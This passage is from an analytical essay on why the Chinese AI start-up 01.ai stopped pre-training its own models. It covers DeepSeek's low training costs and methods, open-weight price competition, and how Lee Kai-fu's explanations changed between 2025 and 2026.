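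Lee said the decision followed a rush of requests from Chinese chief executives in late January. He told Bloomberg on 20 March, according to 01.ai's transcript, that they had come back from the New Year holiday wanting DeepSeek in their companies, then found that it did not connect to their databases or other software, a connection 01.ai would supply. A few days later he told Reuters that it had become "courageous" for a start-up to invest in its own models, according to The News International.

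01.ai therefore stopped pre-training between 7 January, when Lee said that Yi-Lightning-V2 was in development, and the middle of March, probably after the end of January. It is not known what became of Yi-Lightning-V2. The February report allows for a later date within that period, but 01.ai could also have adapted a "lightweight" model from someone else's.

The company still did some training. In November 2025 Lee said it carried out continued training and fine-tuning on leading open models, according to a summary he shared of another Bloomberg interview. Continued training means training an existing model on more text. By June 2026 Huxiu's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026) listed 01.ai's lack of its own foundation model as one of its weaknesses, because its technical progress now depended on what other companies released.

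Later accounts often treat the two decisions as one. *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026), a July 2026 interview with Lee in the Chinese business magazine 企业家杂志, dates the whole retreat to a year and a half earlier, around the time of the transfer. Lee's later claim about the "DeepSeek moment" can explain why 01.ai stopped training smaller models, but not why it had already handed over most of the people who trained them. Their departure also made the decision to stop more likely, because the small team that remained would have struggled to stay ahead of free models from any source, including Alibaba.

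### The staff

Some senior people had left before the transfer. Huang Wenhao, who had told journalists in May 2024 that 01.ai would always pursue larger models, went to ByteDance that August, Wu and Lu reported. Li Xiangang, another core member of the pre-training team, returned to the property company Ke Holdings around the same time. LatePost reported that Cao Dapeng, who ran the consumer productivity products, and Pan Xin, who led work on models that handle images and sound as well as text, also left in 2024.

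When LatePost asked whether the change of strategy had driven people out, Lee said they had left for different reasons. Some wanted to pursue artificial general intelligence, and others could not resist the very high salaries that large companies suddenly offered. He said that most of the executives who reported directly to him from the early days were still there. Gu Xuemei, whom he described in the interview as head of model training, had left by May 2025 to prepare a new venture, according to KrASIA's *01.AI co-founder Gu Xuemei exits firm* (2025). Huxiu counted at least six co-founders and core executives, including Dai Zonghong, who had left by June 2026, but did not give their departure dates.

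Lee also began to spin off businesses so they could raise their own money. In February 2025 TechNode reported plans to spin off 01.ai's digital-human business, which sold computer-generated presenters to shops and restaurants, and a video-editing project called SparkView. Yang Changpeng was to lead the first and Lan Yuchuan the second.

Lee recalled in the 企业家杂志 interview that a third of the desks were empty at one point. He gave no headcount, but the proportion is plausible. The Decoder put 01.ai at 200 employees in March 2025, so a loss of one third would imply an earlier staff of about 300. The difference of about 100 would roughly match the number of people Lee said in May 2024 had worked on models and infrastructure.

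首席人物观, a Chinese profile column, describes some of those who stayed as distracted and others as looking for new jobs. Lee told them that everyone naturally had to think of their own future, and asked only that they look at him and smile when they met him in the corridor.

企业家杂志 reported that Lee ranked the period among the three darkest of his life and that his staff had lost trust in the company. In the same conversation, however, Lee said the change had been painful but did not compare with being sued by Microsoft or with the cancer that had once made him think he might have a hundred days to live.

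## DeepSeek's low-cost models and what they did to a smaller developer's sums

DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, while 01.ai was handing its training teams to Alibaba. V3 is a general-purpose model, and R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built by training V3 further. In reaction to R1, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 per cent on 27 January, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), as investors came to believe that developers would need fewer of its chips.

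DeepSeek was about as old as 01.ai but had a richer parent. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. It paid for DeepSeek's work itself because outside investors saw no business model in it, so DeepSeek did not face the pressure Lee felt to show investors a return.

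### The $5.576 million

The famous cost figure for DeepSeek's V3 model, $5.576 million, comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Pre-training took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, per trillion tokens of text, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for fine-tuning and related work, bringing the total to 2.788 million.

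DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments" on architectures, algorithms and data. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes. The table also does not list salaries or the cost of the R1-type model that supplied reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning.

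Some readers suspected DeepSeek of understating the hours used even for the final training run, so Epoch AI checked them against the amount of computation required. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. At full speed, DeepSeek's chips could have done that in less than a quarter of the reported time. Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were plausible and, if anything, a little high.

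Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 29 per cent more chip-hours than training Yi-Lightning. At the $1.40 an hour that Lee's figures imply, V3 would have cost $3.9 million, compared with his $3 million for Yi-Lightning. V3 was the stronger achievement, since DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet across a wide range of tests. But 01.ai had little left to save on its final training run.

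### What R1 added

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, which is often a mathematics or programming problem whose answers software can check. The training software scores the answers, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then adjusts the model to make answers with positive scores more likely.

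Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that this stage had cost around $1 million. Later that year, the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave a lower figure of $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. About 101,000 of those hours went into R1-Zero, a trial version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Another 41,000 went into R1 itself and 5,000 into preparing examples. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for V3. The total also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, because it counts only H800 hours and those experiments used older A100 chips.

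Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek did not disclose in January how much computing R1 required because the figure would reveal how many chips it had. The later figure makes that less likely, because 512 chips could do the work in under two weeks.

### Estimates of the whole bill

Patel and colleagues compared citing the $6 million headline figure to quoting one item from a bill of materials as the price of the product. They believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. They put DeepSeek's spending on chips at more than $500 million, its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Compressed attention, just one of the methods in V3, had taken a team several months to develop.

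These sums show how much equipment supported a training run that cost less than $6 million. None of them is the development cost of V3, because High-Flyer also uses the chips for trading, and DeepSeek can train and run several generations of models on them.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's spending on research computing, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's. If the final run for V3 was a similar share of the research computing behind it, the total would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million, before salaries. DeepSeek may have been thriftier than the other three, but a company that wanted to repeat its success should still have budgeted tens of millions of dollars. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million.

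### Where the savings came from

The largest saving in training came from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In most layers, each token goes to one shared expert, which handles every token, and to eight of 256 others. A dense model of the same total size would have needed about 18 times as much computing for the same text. It would probably also have performed better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller.

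DeepSeek also found a gentler way to spread tokens evenly among the experts. 01.ai had used a penalty during training, but DeepSeek's researchers warned that a large penalty makes the model worse. They instead adjusted each expert's score according to how many tokens it had been getting. If expert A scores 0.60 for a token and expert B scores 0.58, but A has been getting too many tokens, the software might lower A's score by 0.03 so that the token goes to B. The adjustment affects which expert is chosen, but not how much weight its answer gets. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty to guard against extreme imbalance within a single text.

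Compressed attention saves money mainly when people use the model. It shrinks the intermediate results that a model has to store for earlier text. V3 keeps a short summary for each token and works out the full numbers from it when needed, which takes some extra arithmetic. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93.3 per cent compared with standard attention. At that rate, conversations that took up 100 gigabytes of a chip's memory would take up 6.7, so the same memory could serve about 15 times as many. 01.ai had reached a comparable saving in Yi-Lightning by other means.

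The third method was 8-bit arithmetic. Developers commonly trained models with 16-bit numbers, and halving the length doubles the speed in theory and saves memory. But 8 bits can represent only a few distinct values, so the software has to scale each group of numbers to fit the available range. If one number is a thousand times larger than its neighbours, scaling the group to fit it makes the others so small that they round to zero.

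DeepSeek dealt with this by scaling small groups separately, for example 128 intermediate results at a time, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It kept longer numbers for sensitive parts such as the router and the attention calculations, and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues noted that leading American laboratories had trained in 8 bits for some time, so DeepSeek's contribution was partly to publish the method.

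Finally, DeepSeek made its chips compute while they waited for data. The model's experts are spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel back and forth in nearly every layer. On DeepSeek's cluster, this communication took about as long as the computing, so a chip that did one and then the other would waste about half its rental cost. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which pairs two batches of text so that a chip works on one while data for the other is in transit.

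DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four of the eight-chip machines in the cluster, because the links inside a machine were about three times as fast as those between machines. Epoch AI calculated that without such measures, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days or so of pre-training. Even with them, the chips reached only about 23 per cent of their theoretical speed.

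Most of these methods were public before the DeepSeek moment. DeepSeek had introduced compressed attention with V2 in May 2024, and Epoch AI describes R1 as the result of work DeepSeek built up gradually over that year. The methods were also available to developers with far more chips than 01.ai.

### Free weights and lower prices

DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, its reasoning model at the time. OpenAI's model beat R1 on six of the eleven tests for which DeepSeek reported both models' results. Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell close to cost, and little or none of it to a more efficient model. Patel and colleagues also thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share, and noted that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model a month before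 R1.

DeepSeek's list price was higher than 01.ai's. DeepSeek normally charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3, and about $0.30 during a temporary discount, while 01.ai charged about $0.14 for Yi-Lightning. The greater threat to 01.ai was that customers could download a model as good as V3 for free.

Only the developer of a closed model or its partners can sell access to it, but anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, and those sellers compete until the price is close to the cost of running it. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, described the running costs as "GPUs and energy" in an interview with Gordon (2026) for *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. He said Anthropic also has to build the cost of its research into its prices.

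A free model limits what any other developer can charge. Customers will pay at most the cost of running the free model, plus whatever extra a better model is worth to them. A developer whose model is no better can earn a margin only by running it more cheaply than others run the free one.

The business of hosting open models grew quickly. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models through one interface. During 2025 the number of companies running models for customers there rose from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores. The price of matching the best performance available in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Yet the average price paid per token hardly moved,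 because customers kept switching to better models.

DeepSeek also gave away six smaller models. It made them by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. Lee had said on 7 January that 01.ai would use very large models to improve small ones. Two weeks later, businesses could download small models that DeepSeek had improved the same way.

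Customers still paid for closed models despite free alternatives. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, at six times the average price of open ones. *State of AI* (2026), another study of the same marketplace, concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic could still charge high prices for work where quality matters most.

OpenRouter carries just under 1 per cent of the market, and its users can switch models unusually easily. Its traffic has also changed since then. Gordon reports that in one week of July 2026, Chinese models, nearly all of them free to download, handled 57 per cent of the tokens that American firms used there. These studies found a premium for the best closed models, but Yi-Lightning was a second-tier closed model.

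### DeepSeek's price changes in 2026

DeepSeek's next major release, V4-Pro, shows how quickly one company can change what its competitors can charge. DeepSeek launched the model in April 2026 at $3.48 per million output tokens and soon offered a temporary discount. It made the discount permanent on 22 May, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026). This set the price at $0.87, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*.

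Jiang (2026) writes in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that this cut started another price war. According to The Next Web, Google had repeatedly lowered the price of its Gemini models to compete with open-weight ones. Rai (2026) explains in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that people in the industry began to speak of a DeepSeek "death zone", in which any model that cost more or performed worse would become pointless.

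At the end of June, however, DeepSeek announced a surcharge that would roughly double V4-Pro's price at busy times. In August, while raising money from investors, it went further and set the price at $3.96 during peak hours, which was higher than the launch price, and half that at other times. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价*, calculated that some charges for input text rose twelvefold, and quoted a developer who said that DeepSeek now cost as much as similar models. DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests that it was short of computing power.

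A company deciding in June 2026 whether to train a competing model would have had to assume a price of $0.87. By September it could have hoped for two to four times that. It would still have had to be careful about counting on the higher price, because V4-Pro's weights are free to download and other companies can offer the model for less than DeepSeek charges if their costs are low enough.

### A worked example

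Training a model pays only if the total margin earned over the model's life is greater than the cost of developing it. The margin on a million tokens is their price minus the cost of producing them. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Before | After | After, at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Margin per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
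| Tokens sold | 30 trillion | 30 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Total margin | $60 million | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| Profit or loss | $10 million profit | $3.5 million loss | zero |

At a margin of $2 per million tokens, 30 trillion tokens bring in $60 million, which leaves a profit of $10 million after $50 million in development costs. If development then becomes 90 per cent cheaper, but the methods that made it cheaper and a free competitor push the margin down to five cents, the developer saves $45 million in costs and loses $58.5 million in margin.

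A fall in training costs can therefore force a company to stop training models. The developer saves money once per model but loses margin on every token it sells. In the example, the training cost falls tenfold and the margin per token fortyfold, so the developer must sell 100 trillion tokens to break even, up from 25 trillion. For comparison, OpenRouter handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025 for all developers combined.

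The result depends on how much more people use AI when it becomes cheaper. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a price cut of 1 per cent increases use by slightly more than 1 per cent. If use grew exactly in proportion as the price fell from $3 to $0.30, the developer would sell 300 trillion tokens and make a profit of $10 million, as before. *State of AI* reports that a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. At that rate, the developer would sell no more than about 35 trillion tokens and lose over $3 million.

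Both estimates are a poor guide to a small company's prospects. Demirer and colleagues used daily price differences between companies running the same model, so part of the response they measured is customers switching sellers. A developer gains nothing from this switching if all its rivals cut their prices too. *State of AI* compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. Neither study measures what happens to a company's sales when a model of equal quality becomes free. The example's assumption that sales stay the same is generous, because they could easily fall.

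The assumption that development costs fall tenfold is also generous. If the final training run accounts for $10 million of the original $50 million, and only that part becomes ten times cheaper, development still costs $41 million. At a margin of five cents per million tokens, the developer would have to sell 820 trillion tokens to recover that. It would also have to sell them quickly, because the leading model on OpenRouter in 2025 usually held first place for just a few months, and none of the ten most popular models that December had existed ten months earlier.

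01.ai's position was worse than the "before" column even in October 2024. Its final training run cost only about $3 million, but Lee described the profit on Yi-Lightning as small. If three of the 14 cents it charged per million tokens were margin, 01.ai would have needed to sell 100 trillion tokens to recover the cost of that run. The 2024 price war had therefore taken most of its margin before V3 came out. DeepSeek's models made it harder to believe that a better successor could win the margin back.

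### Larger budgets and a moving frontier

A small developer might accept thin margins for a while if cheaper training let it catch up with the leaders, but the leaders get the same savings and have more money to spend. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one company can spend $500 million on a training run and another $50 million, and that a new method then makes training ten times cheaper. The smaller company can now build the model that its rival could build last year. But if the rival still spends $500 million, it remains ten times ahead in effective computing, and customers compare the smaller company's model with the rival's new one.

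Large laboratories have kept spending. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, and observe that developers respond by spending more in total to get better models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that better models are so valuable that companies quickly reinvest any savings in building them. Patel and colleagues also observed that new demand raised rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips after R1. Higher prices were bad for companies like 01.ai, which by Lee's account rented its computing.

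DeepSeek itself moved to larger training runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. By the formula that Epoch AI applied to V3, training V4-Pro took about three times as much computing as training V3. DeepSeek still judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

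The leading developers' training runs were much bigger than DeepSeek's. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, less than a month after R1, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is at least 30 times as many as V3 needed. Epoch AI expected about 30 models to pass the same mark by the start of 2027 if the trend at the time continued, so a record-size run could become common within two years.

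The cost of such runs has kept rising. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. These estimates are very uncertain and cover only hardware and energy during the run.

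Cheaper computing would not remove the other costs. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. A single frontier training run could now use up the annual budget of $200 million to $300 million that Lee described in January 2025 for a company of 01.ai's size.

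### When cheaper training lets more companies in

Economists normally expect lower costs to attract competitors, and there are signs of that. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 organisations with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, while the number of models rose from 253 to 651. Most of the newcomers offered open-weight models. However, the count includes organisations that only modified someone else's model, and the number of developers with closed models stayed about the same. The increase is therefore weak evidence that more companies could make money from pre-training.

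Meituan, a company known for food delivery, is a better example. In 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that this would have been inconceivable in October 2022, when the United States introduced its chip controls. Cheaper methods probably helped Meituan enter the field. But Meituan also has a large business that can pay for a model and use it, even if no outside customers buy access.

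In the worked example, cheaper development would have helped the company if its margin had fallen less. With 30 trillion tokens sold, it breaks even at a margin of about 17 cents, and above 50 cents it makes more profit than before. A developer can keep such a margin if its model does something that free models do badly.

There is room for this because customers want different things. On OpenRouter, no single model led for every kind of work. Programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones. A developer can also charge more for a very good model, even when its weights are free. In July 2026, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, about 17 times what DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro.

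Lee's argument is therefore strongest for a company that sells general-purpose models by the token, trails the best free model and has no other business to cover its losses. Cheaper training is more likely to help a company with a rich parent, a specialised product or a model close to the frontier. 01.ai was in the weaker position by early 2025, and its position had been worsening since autumn 2024, when it was already competing with Alibaba's free Qwen2.5-72B.

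## Lee's explanation from January 2025 to July 2026

In January 2025, Lee defended the transfer of his training teams by talking about the shrinking returns from larger models, the cost of competing and the patience of investors. He added DeepSeek to his explanation in March. He has repeated the explanation many times since, and DeepSeek is central to some versions and missing from others.

### March 2025: a competitor that charges nothing

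Lee appeared on Bloomberg television on 20 March 2025, three days after 01.ai launched WanZhi, its platform for companies that want to use DeepSeek's models. According to 01.ai's transcript, he said that China had had its "ChatGPT moment" when DeepSeek came out, and suggested calling it the "DeepSeek moment". He was referring to public enthusiasm for the model, which he said everyone had discussed over the New Year holiday. The interest was not always related to business, and one chief executive learned from his employees that they used the model for fortune telling.

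Lee compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows, the core of the operating system, which is no use to an ordinary user on its own. 01.ai would supply the rest, such as the user interface and the connections to a company's databases. He said that kernels had become a commodity, a product that many sellers offer and buyers choose on price, and that expensively trained models now were too. Windows had not become one, he said, and Microsoft still "makes a ton of money" from it. The comparison makes 01.ai's position look stronger than it is, because Microsoft owns its kernel and can keep others from building on it, while any software company can build on DeepSeek.

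He also said that the pre-training of giant models was consolidating in both countries. He guessed that China would end up with three developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance) and the United States with perhaps four. Later in the conversation, he said that most markets had room for only two companies, a winner that made a lot of money and a runner-up that broke even, and that everyone else "dies". (In 01.ai's Chinese version, he says only that most of the others cannot count as successes.) He added that venture capitalists were still keen on AI applications, but that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models", by which he meant frontier models.

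Lee said ByteDance could justify the expense because it could spread the cost over more customers than anyone else. That month he also told the South China Morning Post, in an interview that The Decoder summarised, that a company needed hundreds of millions of users to justify pre-training a model. Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance could do it, he said, "but the rest of us can't". In January he had spoken of $200 million to $300 million a year for a developer of 01.ai's size. Divided among 200 million users, that comes to between $1 and $1.50 each, which a company might recover through advertising or online sales. With one million users, it would have to earn $200 to $300 from each.

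DeepSeek fits awkwardly into that list. Lee told Bloomberg the company was "infinitely lasting" because its founder had enough money to keep funding it at the current level, and he did not mention its users. By his account, a developer needed either a huge customer base or a rich owner, and 01.ai had neither.

Lee thought OpenAI was in trouble as well. He said that it had spent $7 billion on operations in 2024 and that DeepSeek had probably spent 2 per cent of that. He questioned whether OpenAI could keep spending so much when DeepSeek's model was free and nearly as good.

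He gave no source for the 2 per cent, which comes to $140 million a year. That is about 25 times the $5.576 million figure for V3's final training run and about ten times 01.ai's revenue in 2024. Lee therefore didn't believe that $6 million was enough to do what DeepSeek had done, and by his own estimate 01.ai could not have afforded to do the same.

### November 2025: the money that start-ups cannot raise

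Lee had changed his mind about OpenAI by the time Bloomberg interviewed him again in November 2025. In March he had doubted that it could sustain a budget of $7 billion. In the transcript he shared of the November interview, he puts its revenue at $12 billion and its spending at $40 billion, but says that most of the spending was for future revenue. He says that growing two- to fivefold over the next three years would eventually justify the company's valuation.

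Lee now described the difference between the United States and China as one of temperament. In his view, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each hoped to reach artificial general intelligence first and crush the others, like a gifted child who expects to win the Nobel Prize. He compared Chinese developers, who published their models and learned from one another, to a study group of clever children who might not be geniuses.

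The presenter asked how start-ups such as MiniMax and Moonshot compared with the big technology companies. Lee admired their courage but thought it "more prudent" for a small company to build applications on the large companies' models. He doubted that any start-up could raise as much money as OpenAI had, "or even one tenth". He said that start-ups training their own models faced a difficult task because they had less money and fewer top researchers.

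A tenth of OpenAI's spending would be $4 billion a year, which few companies anywhere could raise. A start-up without that much money cannot compete with OpenAI for the lead, but this alone would not stop it from nearly matching OpenAI's models, as Lee had said in March that DeepSeek did with a fiftieth of OpenAI's budget. Lee's pessimism about funding also looks less justified since investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion, as Euronews reported in October 2026, though companies raise much less cash than their valuations.

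The presenter also asked who would pay for innovation if the models were free. Lee answered that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu would, because AI was fundamental to their main businesses. He said they could do so without heavy losses because they spent far less than OpenAI. 01.ai depends on this being true, since its costs stay low only as long as other companies keep publishing good models. It had at least reduced its dependence on any one of them. In March Lee had called DeepSeek his main bet, but now he said that 01.ai would use whichever open model was best and, like Nvidia, didn't care who won.

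### May to early July 2026: a war of resources

The Capgemini Research Institute (2026), the research arm of a French consulting company, interviewed Lee for *开源是实现主权AI的第三条路* about how countries could keep control of the AI they use. He advised most of them against training their own models from scratch. Someone who wants a pizza doesn't need to grow wheat, he said, but can buy a frozen one, add toppings to taste and bake it again. Similarly, a country could take a leading open-weight model and continue training it on texts in its own language and on its own laws. He estimated that this would cost a few per cent as much as training from scratch, perhaps several million dollars instead of several hundred million.

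Those figures are hard to compare with his earlier ones. In 2024 Lee said that 01.ai pre-trained Yi-Lightning from scratch for a little over $3 million, so continued training now cost about as much as a whole pre-training run had two years earlier. Frontier models had become much larger in the meantime, but he may also have been comparing the cost of developing a model with the computing cost of a single continued-training run, in which case continued training would save less than he suggested.

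Still, the comparison adds to the reasons he gave in January 2025. A company deciding whether to train a model compares the result with what it would have otherwise. Suppose that training from scratch costs $200 million and adapting an open model costs $6 million. The company's own model then has to earn $194 million more than the adapted one would. Before good open models existed, a company that didn't train had nothing to sell, so its own model only had to earn back its cost.

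Lee also discussed the retreat in a speech to staff for 01.ai's third anniversary, which 宋 published on 28 May 2026. He said the company's faith in technology had collided with commercial reality, and the pain of this had forced it to change strategy. A friend had advised him to cut the company to ten people and live off its cash for more than a decade. He refused because he had founded 01.ai to pursue a lifelong dream.

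Lee did not mention DeepSeek in the speech. 宋 mentioned it in the introduction to the speech, but as a later event. According to 宋, 01.ai announced on 2 January 2025 that most of its training staff would join Alibaba, and many people took this for a defeat. R1 appeared on 20 January and put all the small model developers under pressure, but 01.ai had more options because it had already changed course. In this account, DeepSeek proved Lee's decision right but had nothing to do with why he made it.

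In June, Lee told Song in an interview that foundation models were a "resource war" that would end with a few companies dominating the industry. He remembered asking how much money 01.ai would have to raise to come first, how likely it was to succeed, and whether this was a fight that suited the company.

These are an investor's questions. In an invented example, a serious attempt at first place costs $4 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of success, so the prize must be worth at least $80 billion to justify it. If the chance were 20 per cent, $20 billion would be enough. A cheaper training method hardly changes the odds if every competitor can use it too. The calculation is valid only if finishing below first is worth nothing, an assumption Lee did not defend in his answer.

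He gave a blunter version to 企业家杂志, published on 5 July. He said 01.ai had been trying out different directions when computing around the world "began to rise madly" and foreign companies were using huge numbers of GPUs and spending large sums of money. (The Chinese phrase could refer to the amount of computing or to its price.) By his account, 01.ai judged that it had no chance of winning and gave up on artificial general intelligence. In this answer, Lee blamed competition from foreign companies with enormous budgets and did not mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its thrift.

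Lee also argued in that interview that model developers would not capture most of the value of AI. He compared them to Intel and AMD in the years when chip performance doubled every few years, and said the chipmakers had not ended up with all the profits of the computer industry.

### The Bloomberg interview of July 2026

Two weeks later Lee spoke to Bloomberg at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Bloomberg's report, published on 20 July, was mainly about 01.ai's planned stock-market listing. According to The Standard's *Lee Kai-fu's AI unicorn eyes HK IPO next year*, 01.ai was raising money before going public in Hong Kong and was dismantling its offshore holding structure to prepare. "We're aiming for 2027, after the fiscal year-end", Lee said. He did not say how much he wanted to raise or from whom.

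贝隆 (2026), in *李开复：不止于“中国版Palantir”，零一万物想重新定义企业AI服务的边界*, quotes more of the television interview. When the presenter pressed Lee on whether the listing would really happen in 2027, he said he hoped so. He said the company still had a good deal of work to do before it could apply, but its financials were ready. He was glad to have given up building models, he said, because 01.ai's spending had fallen sharply over the past year and it could now become profitable fairly soon. He warned investors not to expect the fiftyfold growth of some model developers, because 01.ai was "not a token factory".

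According to Semafor's summary, Lee attributed the retreat to the DeepSeek moment, which had changed the cost structure of training AI systems. He argued that only a few companies could still justify building models from scratch and that the others had to find another business. 01.ai's business was to adapt Chinese open-weight models and sell them with software that combines a client's scattered data for its executives. Lee called the product "Boss AI" and the company "the Palantir of China", after the American company that builds data systems for governments and large businesses. The Next Web adds that clients run the software on their own machines because many no longer want to put sensitive data in the cloud. Lee had no plans to sell in the United States, where buyers are wary of Chinese software.

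In March 2025, Lee used "DeepSeek moment" to describe the excitement that sent chief executives looking for help with DeepSeek, which was good news for a company offering that help. In the reports of July 2026, the phrase instead refers to a change in the economics of training. A month earlier, 宋 had described that change differently, writing that prices for using models had dropped quickly after DeepSeek while the cost of training kept rising.

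It is doubtful whether Lee said the interview's most memorable words. The Next Web quotes him as saying that building from scratch made sense only for a few firms with "essentially bottomless balance sheets", but the Chinese site 36Kr credits the phrase to Bloomberg. The quotation's past tense supports 36Kr's attribution. It says the few "could still justify" the cost and everyone else "needed a new business model", as a reporter would write when summarising Lee's opinion. Lee was still in that market and would more naturally have said "can" and "need". Semafor reports the same two points in the same order without quotation marks. 贝隆 quotes Lee several times but makes the argument about training costs without attributing it to him.

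The phrase is therefore probably a Bloomberg journalist's paraphrase. It is fair, since Lee had said much the same to the South China Morning Post sixteen months earlier.

### November 2026: companies "born to make money"

In November 2026, Lee told *Fortune Daily* that Americans misunderstood Chinese AI. "Chinese companies are born to make money", he said, and they cared less about winning the race to artificial general intelligence. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Lee compared today's model developers with Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance, which had also faced doubts about their business models before becoming some of China's largest companies.

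He also denied that American export controls were the main reason Chinese developers used less computing power. He argued that these developers were frugal by nature because they had different priorities. His emphasis had been different in March 2025, when he said DeepSeek had so few GPUs that it was forced to make them ten times more effective, and he gave Capgemini a similar explanation in May 2026. Even in the *Fortune Daily* interview, he agreed that the restrictions had shaped how Chinese companies build models.

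If Chinese companies put profit first by nature, that largely explains 01.ai's retreat, because any such company would drop work that loses money. But it also makes it harder to explain why other Chinese start-ups kept training models, unless they expected to profit from it.

Lee's estimates of how far Chinese models trailed the American leaders also grew over this period. In November 2025 he put the gap at three to six months, and said he had been giving that figure for a year and a half. He told Capgemini in May 2026 that it was six to nine months, and by November 2026 he was saying six to twelve. These are rough impressions, and he may not have been comparing the same models each time. If he is right, however, a start-up's chance of coming first had shrunk further since 01.ai gave up.

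### The argument step by step

Lee has never set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from his statements between March 2025 and July 2026, it runs as follows:

1. Cost: training a competitive general-purpose model from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars.
2. Cost: a company can adapt a good open-weight model for a few per cent of that.
3. Price: because DeepSeek and others give their models away, a developer can earn little from the model itself.
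4. Price and access to capital: only a company with hundreds of millions of users, or with a very rich owner, can cover the cost in some other way.
5. Access to capital: investors have lost interest in funding frontier models, and a Chinese start-up cannot raise even a tenth of what OpenAI does.
6. Chance of coming first: the market will reward one or two winners, and a start-up with less money and fewer researchers is unlikely to be among them.

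Conclusion: only a few very rich companies should still build models from scratch, and a company like 01.ai should build on theirs.

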